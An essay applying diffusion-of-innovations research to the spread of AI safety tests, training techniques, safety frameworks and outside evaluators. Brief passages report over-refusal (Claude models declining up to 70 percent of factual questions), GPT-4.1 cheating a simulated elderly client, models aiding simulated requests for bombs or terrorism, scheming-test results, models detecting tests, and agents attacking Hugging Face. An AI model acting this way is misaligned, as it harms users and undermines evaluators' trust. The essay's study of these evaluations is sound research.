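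Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation, one AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings over a long conversation, and another model scores the transcript. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) give an example from an earlier Anthropic auditing system in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. In a short paragraph, they told the auditor to pose as a partner at a wealth management firm and plant a file announcing that the AI adviser would soon have to favour high-risk investments. The auditor turned this into a transcript of about 6,000 words, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee products for a cautious 68-year-old client.

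The researchers meant to test whether the model would try to preserve its goals, but the auditor didn't follow the plan exactly, and they instead found that the model was willing to cheat a client. A cheap trial like this is good for finding problems, but it may not answer the tester's original question.

The clearest evidence of uptake comes from specialist testers. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* reports that it tried Inspect internally for three months and then decided to retire its own framework, which is much as Rogers described trialability. METR told the UK AI Security Institute that Inspect is central to METR's evaluations, and Inspect's creator says that hundreds of users have contributed to it. The UK AI Security Institute says that contributors in Inspect's first months already included frontier labs and other countries'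 safety institutes.

Petri has a shorter record. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic says it has used the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this shows continued use by the inventor rather than diffusion. Use by the UK AI Security Institute is stronger evidence of diffusion. The institute used a version of Petri on Sonnet 4.5 before the public release, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) mentions later research there. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator. The institute lists Petri as an extension to Inspect, so an organisation that already uses Inspect should find Petri easier to try.

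Most of this evidence comes from the tools' makers, and an organisation can contribute code without adopting a test. The evidence supports the claim that Inspect has spread widely among organisations that evaluate AI. It doesn't show that frontier developers use Inspect before every release, or that any of Anthropic's rivals routinely uses Petri.

Trying a test is also different from trying a safeguard. Inspect can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but the developer still has to find a remedy and pay for it. The test makes a remedy such as refusal training easier to try, since the developer can run the test before and after the training and compare the results.

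Another weakness of easy trials is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem with an add-on to Petri that can run tests with a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that normally surrounds it. This makes the trial more informative, but outsiders may lack the real prompt and software, so the most realistic version is easiest for the developer to run.

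### Observability

An adopter can learn about an innovation by experimenting with it (trialability) or by seeing the results others have had with it (observability).

People can see an innovation in use without seeing its results. Rogers gives the example of solar water heaters in California, where one block may have three or four while many other blocks have none. A neighbour can see a panel from the street but has to ask how much money it saves. Rogers thought visible innovations spread faster partly because people ask about them, and that innovations consisting only of ideas spread more slowly because they are harder to observe.

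Data filtering is less visible than a solar panel. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had said publicly that they filter harmful material out of pre-training data. None had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed or how it judged success. A rival could learn from these statements that filtering is normal practice, but not whether it works. (Harm that never happens is invisible in any case, so the results that others might see are mostly test scores.)

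OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models much more closely in the summer of 2025. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with testing, then each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Bowman and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's models for Anthropic, found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, cooperating too readily with simulated users who wanted help with drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks.

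OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

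These results are real, but they apply to whole models. Anthropic can't tell from them which part of OpenAI's training made o3 behave better than GPT-4o. OpenAI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to do best, and took this as support for its own approach to safety. Its tests of Claude complicate that reading, because OpenAI could compare the same model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests for scheming, and the Claude models did worse in one jailbreak scenario.

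To see whether a technique works, an observer needs two models that are as alike as possible apart from that technique. O'Brien and colleagues provided such models for data filtering. The cross-tests allowed a similar comparison for reasoning, but not for most of the training methods the two companies use.

Unfamiliarity with the other company's models also made the results less clear. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attribute these mistakes to their own setup, and neither company claimed that the comparison was precise. The results were also slightly out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

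The exchange seems to have spread knowledge about testing more than it spread safeguards. Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tests. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched research priorities it already had, which suggests that the findings confirmed OpenAI's plans more than they led it to imitate Anthropic.

The companies drew different lessons about the effort involved. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run overall and wanted more shared testing software. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination took substantial logistical investment. They expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing and thought publishing test materials would scale better. Both accounts can be right, because running a test is easier than arranging one with a competitor. If so, tools such as Inspect and Petri may do more for observability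 than further joint exercises, provided their users publish the results.

### Scoring three techniques

The scores below are the author's judgement, not measurements. They assume the adopter is a frontier developer that keeps its weights private. Low complexity and high compatibility, trialability and observability help adoption. The table gives no totals because nothing justifies weighting the four attributes equally.

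| Technique | Compatibility | Complexity | Trialability | Observability | Where a fair scorer could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering hazardous biology from pre-training data | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Trialability is medium if results from small models carry over to large ones |
| Refusal training | High | Low | High | Medium | Complexity is high if the task includes deciding exactly which requests to refuse |
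| Automated audits with Petri | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Compatibility is high for a team that already uses Inspect, and low for one whose models need different software |

Filtering's compatibility is the hardest score to settle. A data engineer could reasonably rate it high because the company already filters the same documents for other reasons, while a manager responsible for the release date could rate it low because the company might not discover a mistake until it had paid for the whole training run. Refusal training's observability is also debatable. Anyone can ask a chatbot a dangerous question and watch it refuse, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

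## Which attributes predict adoption

Rogers considered relative advantage and compatibility the most important of his five attributes. A single study can't test that ranking, because it usually covers one innovation and one group of adopters, and studies of different innovations often contradict each other. Several teams have therefore used meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Their results support Rogers fairly well on relative advantage and compatibility, but the evidence on the other three attributes is thinner or more mixed. Among organisations, the five attributes together account for less than a quarter of the differences in adoption.

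### Counting signs

Tornatzky and Klein's *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation* (1982) is the most influential of these reviews and also the weakest statistically. They reviewed 75 articles and concluded that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent relationship with adoption. Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014), in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems Research*, found 964 works that cited the review.

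Few of the 75 articles reported correlations that the reviewers could use. A correlation measures how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. According to Weigel and colleagues, Tornatzky and Klein had five usable correlations for relative advantage, thirteen for compatibility and seven for complexity, although 21 articles had studied complexity. The reviewers couldn't test trialability or observability.

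Tornatzky and Klein then looked only at whether each correlation was positive or negative. If an attribute had nothing to do with adoption, each study would be as likely to find a positive correlation as a negative one, like the toss of a coin. All five correlations for relative advantage were positive, and the probability of that happening by chance is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

For complexity, six of the seven correlations were negative, as Rogers's theory predicts. There is one way to get seven negatives out of seven and there are seven ways to get exactly six, so the probability of at least six is

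(1 + 7)/2⁷ = 8/128 = 0.0625.

For compatibility, the published probability of 0.046 matches ten positive correlations out of thirteen.

Complexity narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance level. Relative advantage and compatibility meet it only because the test is one-sided, meaning it counts only results in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is reasonable when a theory predicted the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would double the probabilities and leave all three attributes above 0.05.

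The method also ignores effect size and sample size, so a correlation of 0.02 from thirty firms counts as much as one of 0.60 from five hundred. With four studies or fewer, even unanimous results would not reach statistical significance, since the probability of four results all pointing in a given direction by chance is (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. Trialability and observability were missing from the final list because there was too little data on them, so their absence is not evidence of how much they matter.

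Later researchers nevertheless seem to have treated the list as a guide to what was worth measuring. Vagnani and Volpe (2017), in *Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations*, found that trialability and observability were the least studied of the five attributes, and cite Tornatzky and Klein's findings as one reason. These two attributes may therefore have remained little studied partly because the early evidence on them was thin.

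### Averaging the correlations

Modern meta-analyses average the correlations themselves and give larger samples more weight. Weigel and colleagues started with the 964 works that cited Tornatzky and Klein and ended with 58 usable studies of information systems, from online banking to data warehouses. The adopters in these studies included consumers, employees and firms. The researchers combined actual adoption and intention to adopt into a single outcome.

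Vagnani and Volpe pooled 165 studies published between 1995 and 2015, including only decisions made in organisations. About two-thirds of the studies concerned technical systems such as e-commerce or software for managing a firm's operations. Vagnani and Volpe also corrected the correlations for unreliable questionnaires, which raised the figure for relative advantage from 0.34 to 0.39.

The table gives both sets of averages. The square of a correlation, usually called the variance explained, is the share of the variation in adoption that is associated with variation in the attribute.

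| Attribute | Information systems (58 studies) | Variance explained | Organisations (165 studies) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 0.42 | 18% | 0.39 | 15% |
| Compatibility | 0.43 | 18% | 0.36 | 13% |
| Complexity | −0.28 | 8% | −0.33 | 11% |
| Trialability | 0.32 | 10% | 0.11 | 1% |
| Observability | 0.38 | 14% | 0.30 | 9% |

Relative advantage and compatibility are the strongest predictors of adoption in both meta-analyses, though the gaps are small. In the 58 studies, observability is close behind them. The two meta-analyses share some studies, so their agreement supports Rogers less strongly than two independent results would.

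Squared correlations, such as the 15 percent here, can make a useful predictor look worthless. Suppose half of a group of firms adopt an innovation, and half of the group rate its advantage as high. If the correlation between high ratings and adoption is 0.39, about 70 percent of the firms that rate the advantage as high adopt the innovation, against 30 percent of the others. With trialability's correlation of 0.11, the split would be roughly 55 to 45.

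Together, the attributes explain less of the variation in adoption than the last column's total of 49 percent, because they partly measure the same thing. For example, a firm that sees a large advantage in an innovation also tends to find it compatible (the correlation between those two ratings is 0.47). In a regression fitted to Vagnani and Volpe's published correlations, relative advantage, compatibility and complexity together explain about 22 percent of the variation in adoption. Adding trialability and observability raises this only to about 23 percent. The calculation is rough because each correlation comes from a different set of studies.

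Most of the variation must therefore come from something else. Rogers's five attributes are only some of those studied. *Innovation adoption attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014) reviewed research on thirty. The managers' circumstances matter too. In Vagnani and Volpe's data, adoption had a correlation of 0.38 with the pressure managers felt from owners, customers or competitors, almost the same as with relative advantage, and 0.40 with their sense of having the necessary skills, money and time.

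### Complexity can go either way

The average correlation for complexity is clearly negative, but results vary widely around the averages. Weigel and colleagues report this variation as an 80 percent credibility interval, which estimates the range containing the middle 80 percent of true correlations across settings. A confidence interval, by contrast, shows how uncertain the average is.

To calculate the credibility interval, they first removed the scatter that comes from small samples. The remaining standard deviation for complexity, a measure of how much the true correlations differ, was 0.25. In a normal distribution, the middle 80 percent lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the average:

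−0.28 ± (1.28 × 0.25) = −0.60 to 0.04.

The interval includes zero because complexity's average is fairly close to zero and its correlations vary more than those of any other attribute. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, complexity has no effect or a positive one in about 13 percent of settings. The intervals for the other four attributes do not include zero.

One possible reason people would be more likely to adopt something complicated is that powerful tools tend to be complicated, and buyers put up with the difficulty to get the power. Another is that people find out how complicated a tool is only after they have started using it.

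A smaller meta-analysis of 30 papers, *Intention to use and Adoption of IT Innovations in Organizations* (Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), gives some support to both explanations. It treated intention and adoption separately, and found that complexity had a correlation of −0.32 with the intention to use an innovation but only 0.02 with adoption. The researchers suggest that organisations accept complexity when the advantages are large enough. The same pattern would appear if adopters learned from experience that the innovation was harder than it had looked, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations using a survey taken at one moment. Results also varied widely among the 18 studies behind the figure of 0.02, so complexity may still matter a great deal in particular cases.

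### Why trialability falls so far

Trialability has a correlation of 0.32 in one meta-analysis and 0.11 in the other, by far the largest gap in the table. Part of the gap comes from a single survey of 666 people about mobile banking, which found a correlation of 0.70 and makes up 18 percent of Weigel and colleagues' sample for trialability. Without it, their average would drop from 0.32 to about 0.24. Chauhan and colleagues found a similar correlation for adoption by organisations, 0.26, but from only six studies.

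The evidence suggests that the inclusion of consumers in the 58 studies does not explain the rest. Vagnani and Volpe compare their results with a meta-analysis of consumers by Arts, Frambach and Bijmolt (2011), in which trialability's correlation was only 0.03.

Some studies found less adoption where trials seemed easier, which lowers the average for organisations. Vagnani and Volpe identify three studies with a significant negative result. Those studies' explanation is that a system with many connected parts is hard to try, but firms without the system don't realise this. Vagnani and Volpe also guess that managers who expect a difficult trial may investigate more thoroughly and end up more convinced.

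The way researchers measure trialability may matter more than either explanation. Researchers usually ask whether a firm could try the innovation, not whether it did. Any Iowa farmer could have planted a trial acre of hybrid corn, so adopters and non-adopters would have given the same answer to that question. The correlation between trialability and adoption would then have been close to zero, even if the trial acre convinced most of the adopters. Similarly, every AI company can download the testing framework Inspect for free, so the opportunity to try it can't explain why only some use it.

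The low correlation therefore suggests that offering a trial achieves little unless somebody takes it up, and is poor evidence that trials are useless.

### What the surveys leave out

Most of the studies behind these averages are cross-sectional and measured opinions and adoption at the same time. In Vagnani and Volpe's sample, about 31 percent of the organisations had already adopted the innovation when surveyed. Their managers may have rated it highly because they had used it and liked it, or because they had to justify buying it. In either case, adoption produced the rating, so the correlation overstates how well a rating predicts a later decision.

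Researchers could often ask organisations that had not adopted an innovation only about their intentions, and the wording of the question makes a large difference. Vagnani and Volpe found that a favourable attitude correlated at 0.71 with what managers said they intended to do, but at only 0.45 with what they expected to happen. The two answers can differ because, for example, a manager who intends to adopt an innovation may expect the budget to run out.

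The format of a questionnaire can also inflate correlations. Someone who tends to tick "agree" will do so both when asked whether an innovation is useful and when asked whether the firm plans to adopt it. The correlation between attitude and adoption was 0.61 in studies that used the same format for both questions and 0.46 in studies that used different formats. Vagnani and Volpe didn't run this comparison for Rogers's five attributes, but the correlations for those attributes are probably somewhat inflated too, since more than half of the reports used the same format throughout.

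The evidence is also limited for comparing AI safety techniques, because only 5 percent of the studies in the larger meta-analysis looked at more than one technology. The rest examined why some firms adopted a single innovation and others did not. Those results can help explain why one developer filters its training data and another doesn't, but they are much weaker evidence on why refusal training has spread further than data filtering.

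Vagnani and Volpe also excluded studies of what happened after adoption, so their figures can't show which attributes keep a practice in full use.

### Does an innovation have attributes of its own?

Downs and Mohr raised a more basic objection in 1976. As Vagnani and Volpe summarise it, an innovation's attributes depend on the organisation considering it, so researchers shouldn't expect an attribute to have the same relationship with adoption everywhere. Whether an innovation is compatible depends partly on the adopter, just as whether a product is affordable depends on the buyer as well as the price. On this view, an average over many pairings of innovation and adopter may not describe any of them.

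Data filtering is an example from AI safety, since it suits developers that publish their models' weights better than those that keep them private.

Rogers's definitions answer part of the objection. He defined the attributes as perceptions, and each firm gives its own rating in the surveys, so each rating already describes an innovation in relation to a particular firm. The definitions don't settle whether a high rating has the same effect on every firm.

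Relative advantage has a fairly consistent positive effect on adoption. All 32 correlations that Weigel and colleagues collected were positive. Vagnani and Volpe's larger sample included a study with a significant negative result. The study attributed this result to firms' poor understanding of the benefits and to barriers that outweighed them.

The strength of the effect is much less stable. The 80 percent credibility interval for relative advantage runs from 0.15 to 0.69, so relative advantage could explain about 2 percent of the variation in adoption in one setting and 48 percent in another. Vagnani and Volpe estimate that random error from small samples accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in the studies' results for relative advantage. The rest comes from differences between the studies, including their methods and the organisations they covered.

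Downs and Mohr were therefore largely right about strength. Their argument is compatible with predicting that a bigger advantage will usually help adoption, but it makes it unwise to use 0.39 from a table as a weight for a particular company.

### Evidence from software developers

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from research on tools that help programmers find security flaws. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues chose to study these tools in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015) partly because they are a preventive innovation.

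The researchers surveyed programmers in two rounds. In the first, they contacted people at 14 companies, and most of those who replied never used security tools. In the second, they surveyed five mailing lists for users of such tools. For each of 39 statements, they calculated how much the odds of using the tools rose with each additional point of agreement on a five-point scale.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Change in the odds of use per point of agreement |
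|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | × 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | × 4.37 |
| They are cost-effective | × 3.95 |
| I know how to try them out | × 3.18 |
| They present their findings understandably | × 1.96 |
| Their internal workings are complex | × 1.88 |
| I work on software for which security is very important | × 1.49 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a programmer with a 20 percent chance of using security tools, multiplying the odds by 4.46 raises the chance to about 53 percent.

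Seeing what other people did with the tools was the strongest predictor of use, and it remained the strongest, at 3.69, when Witschey and colleagues put all the statements into one model. Believing that security was important predicted use only weakly. Users were somewhat more likely than non-users to say that the tools were complex inside, which fits the idea that people learn how complex something is by using it.

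The top result concerns seeing the tools in use, whereas Rogers's observability is about seeing results. The difference between 4.46 and 4.37 is also far too small to show that colleagues matter more than bosses.

The biggest problem is how the researchers recruited their sample. They found 59 of the 123 people they counted as users through the mailing lists, but only 2 of the 132 non-users. People on a mailing list for users of a security tool see what others do with it, so some of the apparent effect of seeing others use the tool may come from where the researchers looked for users.

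Another strong predictor of use in the combined model was programmers saying that security tools analysed their software when it was built or tested. This result is partly circular, because the question that defined a frequent user already included people whose code the tools checked automatically. The survey is better evidence that company arrangements and colleagues' example are associated with use than of how much each contributes.

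*Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) traces how 12 tools spread through npm, a large collection of open-source JavaScript packages. The tools included ones that test code automatically or keep track of outdated components. Many projects display a small badge for each tool on their front page, and the project's edit history shows when the badge appeared. This let the researchers date each adoption without relying on questionnaires or anyone's memory.

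Lamba and colleagues used survival analysis, which doctors also use to study how long patients live after treatment. At each point in time, the model compares the projects that adopt a tool with those that have not yet adopted it, so it can test whether projects connected to earlier adopters adopt sooner than others. All the tools were free online and closely integrated with GitHub, the site that hosted the projects, so the researchers expected them to be about equally easy to try. That made it easier to study the other attributes.

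Connections between projects helped explain adoption. Sharing code contributors mattered most, more than technical dependence, where one project uses another's code. This supports the idea that tools spread through contact, and it is stronger evidence than the survey's because the researchers knew the order of events.

It still doesn't prove that one person persuaded another. A programmer who likes a testing tool may simply install it on every project she joins. The tool still spreads, but because people move between projects. Badges are also an imperfect measure of adoption, since a project can use a tool without displaying its badge or keep the badge after it stops using the tool.

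A survey of 268 software professionals by Rahman and colleagues, cited by Lamba and colleagues, found instead that compatibility with existing tools and workflows was the strongest predictor of using build automation. The most important attribute seems to depend on the tool and the people using it, much as Downs and Mohr would have expected.

### What carries over to frontier developers

The main effects probably have the same direction in AI companies as in the many other organisations where they have been found. A developer is therefore more likely to adopt a safety technique that benefits the developer itself and fits its existing work.

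The effect sizes carry over much less well to frontier AI developers. The median organisation in Vagnani and Volpe's sample had 100 employees, and the innovations came from outside the firm. A frontier developer is much larger and often invents the safety techniques it uses, as Anthropic did with its constitutional classifiers. A company that builds a technique for its own needs has already settled many of the questions about advantage and fit that an outside buyer would have to ask.

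There are also too few frontier developers to check the figures directly. With ten companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.39 with 80 percent probability would take about 49 companies, and detecting one of 0.11 would take about 650. A study of the leading developers could therefore easily find no significant effect of relative advantage, even if the effect were as strong there as elsewhere. It could also find a large correlation by chance.

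The averages are therefore not reliable weights for the earlier scores of data filtering, refusal training and Petri. Refusal training ranks above filtering whatever the weights. The weights would matter, however, in comparing a technique that fits well but is hard to try with one that is easy to try but fits badly. The meta-analyses give a weak reason to favour the one that fits well, because the surveys measured trialability poorly.

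The research on programmers is more useful for understanding adoption within a company than between companies. A frontier developer's engineers and teams decide every day whether to run an optional test or read a monitoring alert. They resemble the programmers in the two software studies much more than a frontier developer resembles a small firm buying accounting software. A developer that wants its teams to use a safety tool could show some teams how others use it, leave the rest alone for a few months, and compare how often each group runs the tool. This could establish whether seeing others use the tool causes teams to use it more, which none of the surveys could do.

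## Who adopts first, and whom the others follow

A technique's attributes can't explain why one company adopts it years before a rival that faces much the same choice. The difference depends partly on the adopters' own characteristics and partly on their influence on one another. Researchers have found this influence much harder to prove than it first appeared.

### Five categories cut from one curve

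Rogers sorted adopters by how early they adopted compared with the average. He assumed that adoption dates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and divided the curve at its mean and at whole standard deviations on either side.

| Category | Time of adoption | Share | Out of ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the mean | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| Early adopters | Between two and one before | 13.5% | 1.35 |
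| Early majority | Less than one before | 34% | 3.4 |
| Late majority | Less than one after | 34% | 3.4 |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% | 1.6 |

The percentages come from the bell curve, so any normally distributed set of adoption dates would give the same ones, even if the adopters had identical characters and differed only in luck.

Rogers found that earlier adopters tended to have more schooling, higher social status and more contacts outside their own community than later adopters. But he described the adopter categories as simplifications of a continuum, and rejected the marketing consultant Geoffrey Moore's claim that a "chasm" separates early adopters from the majority.

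Diffusion theory defines innovators as the first 2.5 percent of adopters, which would be one firm in a group of forty developers but only a quarter of a firm in a group of ten. In a group that small, calling a company an innovator means little more than that it adopted first.

### Outside influence and imitation

In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that separates two reasons for adopting. The chance that a company without the innovation adopts it in the next short period is

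p + qF,

where F is the share of companies that have already adopted. The number p stands for outside influence, which works the same however many others have adopted. Advertising and laws belong here. So does a newsletter that Google engineers post in the company's toilets, which, according to Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, researchers found effective at getting developers to try new tools. The number q stands for imitation, which grows with the number of adopters. It covers admiration for a rival's success, but also fear of looking worse than the rival.

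Only companies that have not yet adopted can do so, which gives the growth equation

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

If p is zero, this is the logistic curve, which can't start from zero adopters because there would be nobody to imitate. A positive p produces the first adopters.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) averaged 213 applications of such models, mostly to commercial products, and found a p of about 0.03 a year and a q of about 0.38. With these values, ten developers would together produce 0.3 adoptions a year at first (10 × 0.03), so the first adoption would take a little over three years on average. Once five had adopted, each of the other five would adopt at a rate of 0.22 a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5), so the next adoption would take about eleven months on average.

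Nobody can estimate p and q well from a dozen real firms. Only the timing of the first adoption depends on p alone, because the first adopter has no one to imitate. Later adoptions give some information about p, but their timing also depends on q. A 95 percent confidence interval for a rate estimated from one waiting time runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to nearly four times it. The waiting time is itself uncertain, since it depends on when the firms could first have adopted.

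The researcher also has to estimate how many firms will ever adopt. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that fitting the Bass model to a short run of data tends to underestimate that number and overestimate imitation. If a government sets a deadline midway through the adoption period, the sudden rise in adoptions can also look like strong imitation (a large q).

### Did the doctors copy one another?

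An opinion leader is a member of a social system who informally influences what others think or do, and does so fairly often. Rogers found the most opinion leaders among the early adopters, the group that adopts after the innovators. He thought innovators were often too unusual for their neighbours to trust. Researchers commonly identify opinion leaders by asking people whom they go to for advice and counting how often each person is named.

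James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel used this method in the best-known study of opinion leadership, which they published in full as *Medical Innovation* in 1966. They asked doctors in four Illinois towns to name the colleagues they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially. Then they checked pharmacists' records to see when 125 of these doctors first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic introduced in late 1953. Unlike Ryan and Gross in Iowa, they therefore had a map of who knew whom and adoption dates that didn't depend on anyone's memory.

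Doctors adopted earlier if many colleagues named them. Adoption among these doctors accelerated, as it would if each new prescriber persuaded others, while isolated doctors adopted at a steadier rate. In the first months, doctors who knew each other also tended to start prescribing at about the same time.

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already prescribed, so they had little reason to consult a colleague before trying it. Drug companies had also promoted it aggressively. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added figures they had collected on medical journal advertising to the statistical model, the effect of colleagues disappeared.

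Doctors who know each other may read the same journals. If an advertisement persuades two of them in the same month, researchers using a model with no data on advertising may conclude that one persuaded the other.

The doctors in the reanalysis may still have influenced one another, because the sample was small and the advertising figures measured how much the companies advertised, not which doctors noticed. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) later studied a different drug and found that, after accounting for marketing, doctors still influenced one another. Social contagion occurs in some settings, but researchers need to measure other possible causes, such as marketing, before concluding that it explains adoption.

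The same problem affects much newer evidence. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used Microsoft's records to follow its engineers as they gained access to Copilot CLI, an AI system that writes and runs code from a text terminal. For each week, the researchers compared engineers who tried it for the first time with those who still hadn't, controlling for calendar week, division, seniority and past coding activity.

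| Who had used the tool in the past two weeks | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of the colleagues who exchanged code reviews with the engineer | +54% | rose similarly |

The comparison is with engineers who had no such colleagues using the tool. If an engineer had a 2 percent chance of trying the tool in a given week, a 216 percent increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 6 percent.

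The order of the results is a reason to be cautious about copying as an explanation, although it is a natural one. If engineers mainly copied what they saw, one might expect code reviewers to matter more than engineers who share a manager's manager, because reviewers see each other's work closely and the others may hardly meet. A senior manager who arranged training or encouraged use would produce a strong association in adoption across that part of the company even without copying, much as the advertising did among the doctors. Murphy-Hill and colleagues controlled for broad divisions, which would not remove the influence of a manager further down.

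The study also shows that early trial is a poor sign of lasting adoption. Engineers who had used an older version of Copilot on more than 60 days had 83 percent higher odds of trying the new tool than engineers who had never used the older version. But all the groups with earlier experience had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of continuing to use the new tool.

### Who published a frontier safety framework, and when

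For frontier safety frameworks, the order of publication is known fairly precisely.

| When | Who published | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| Around February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 12 |

When METR updated its comparison of the policies in December 2025, still only twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had one.

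Rogers's categories give odd results here. If Naver and Magic published in July 2024 and the last seven companies in February 2025, the mean date is 12.5 months after Anthropic's, with a standard deviation of 5.9 months. The cut-off for innovators is two standard deviations before the mean, or 0.7 months after Anthropic's date, so Anthropic qualifies by about three weeks. OpenAI is an early adopter, the next three companies are the early majority, and the last seven are the late majority.

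If the eight signatories without a full framework, including the partial cases of IBM and Samsung, all published one in January 2027, the mean would move to 23.5 months and the standard deviation to 14.2. There would be no innovators, Anthropic would become an early adopter, and the seven companies from 2025 would join the early majority, even though none of these companies would have done anything differently.

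The dates are more useful for judging why companies adopted. In Seoul, the signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Five of the twenty had a framework by September 2024, and no others seem to have published one through January 2025. Seven more then did so around the deadline. In the Bass model, imitation depends on F, the share of companies that have already adopted, which had stayed at a quarter for months. Such imitation can't explain why so many companies published just then, but a shared deadline easily can.

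Government pressure had limits too. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no full framework. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, so a new framework from one of them will be weak evidence that it imitated other companies.

OpenAI's decision in 2023 is harder to explain, because several influences came at about the same time. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September. That autumn, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and in late October OpenAI announced that it was developing a similar policy. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, answering the government or finishing something already under way. We can't separate these explanations with evidence from only one company over about five weeks.

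When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the broader approach that inspired it. METR advised the potential adopters from outside the group, so in Bass's terms its influence belongs in p. Anthropic was the first adopter, but METR may have been at least as important to the spread of the idea.

People who changed employers could also have carried the policy with them, much as shared contributors may have carried tools between the open-source projects that Lamba and colleagues studied. AI companies have many such connections. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked there. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI more than two years before either company had a framework, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, when both companies already had one. These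 moves show that the companies' safety staff knew one another and could easily have shared ideas, but not that an employee brought the policy from one company to another.

The best-supported account is that Anthropic and METR supplied a template, governments turned it into a shared commitment, and the Paris deadline determined when most companies acted. If so, the first adopter influenced the others largely through governments. This is an inference from dates and public statements, and internal records could disprove it.

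### The pledge to let evaluators in

OpenAI's imitation of Anthropic was much easier to see in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to embed outside evaluators. Such evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training and talk to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day.

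A reply that fast is strong evidence that Anthropic's announcement prompted Altman's, though OpenAI may have considered the idea before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days.

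Anthropic also moved first on the details. On 18 September, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

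Anthropic gives METR fairly generous terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

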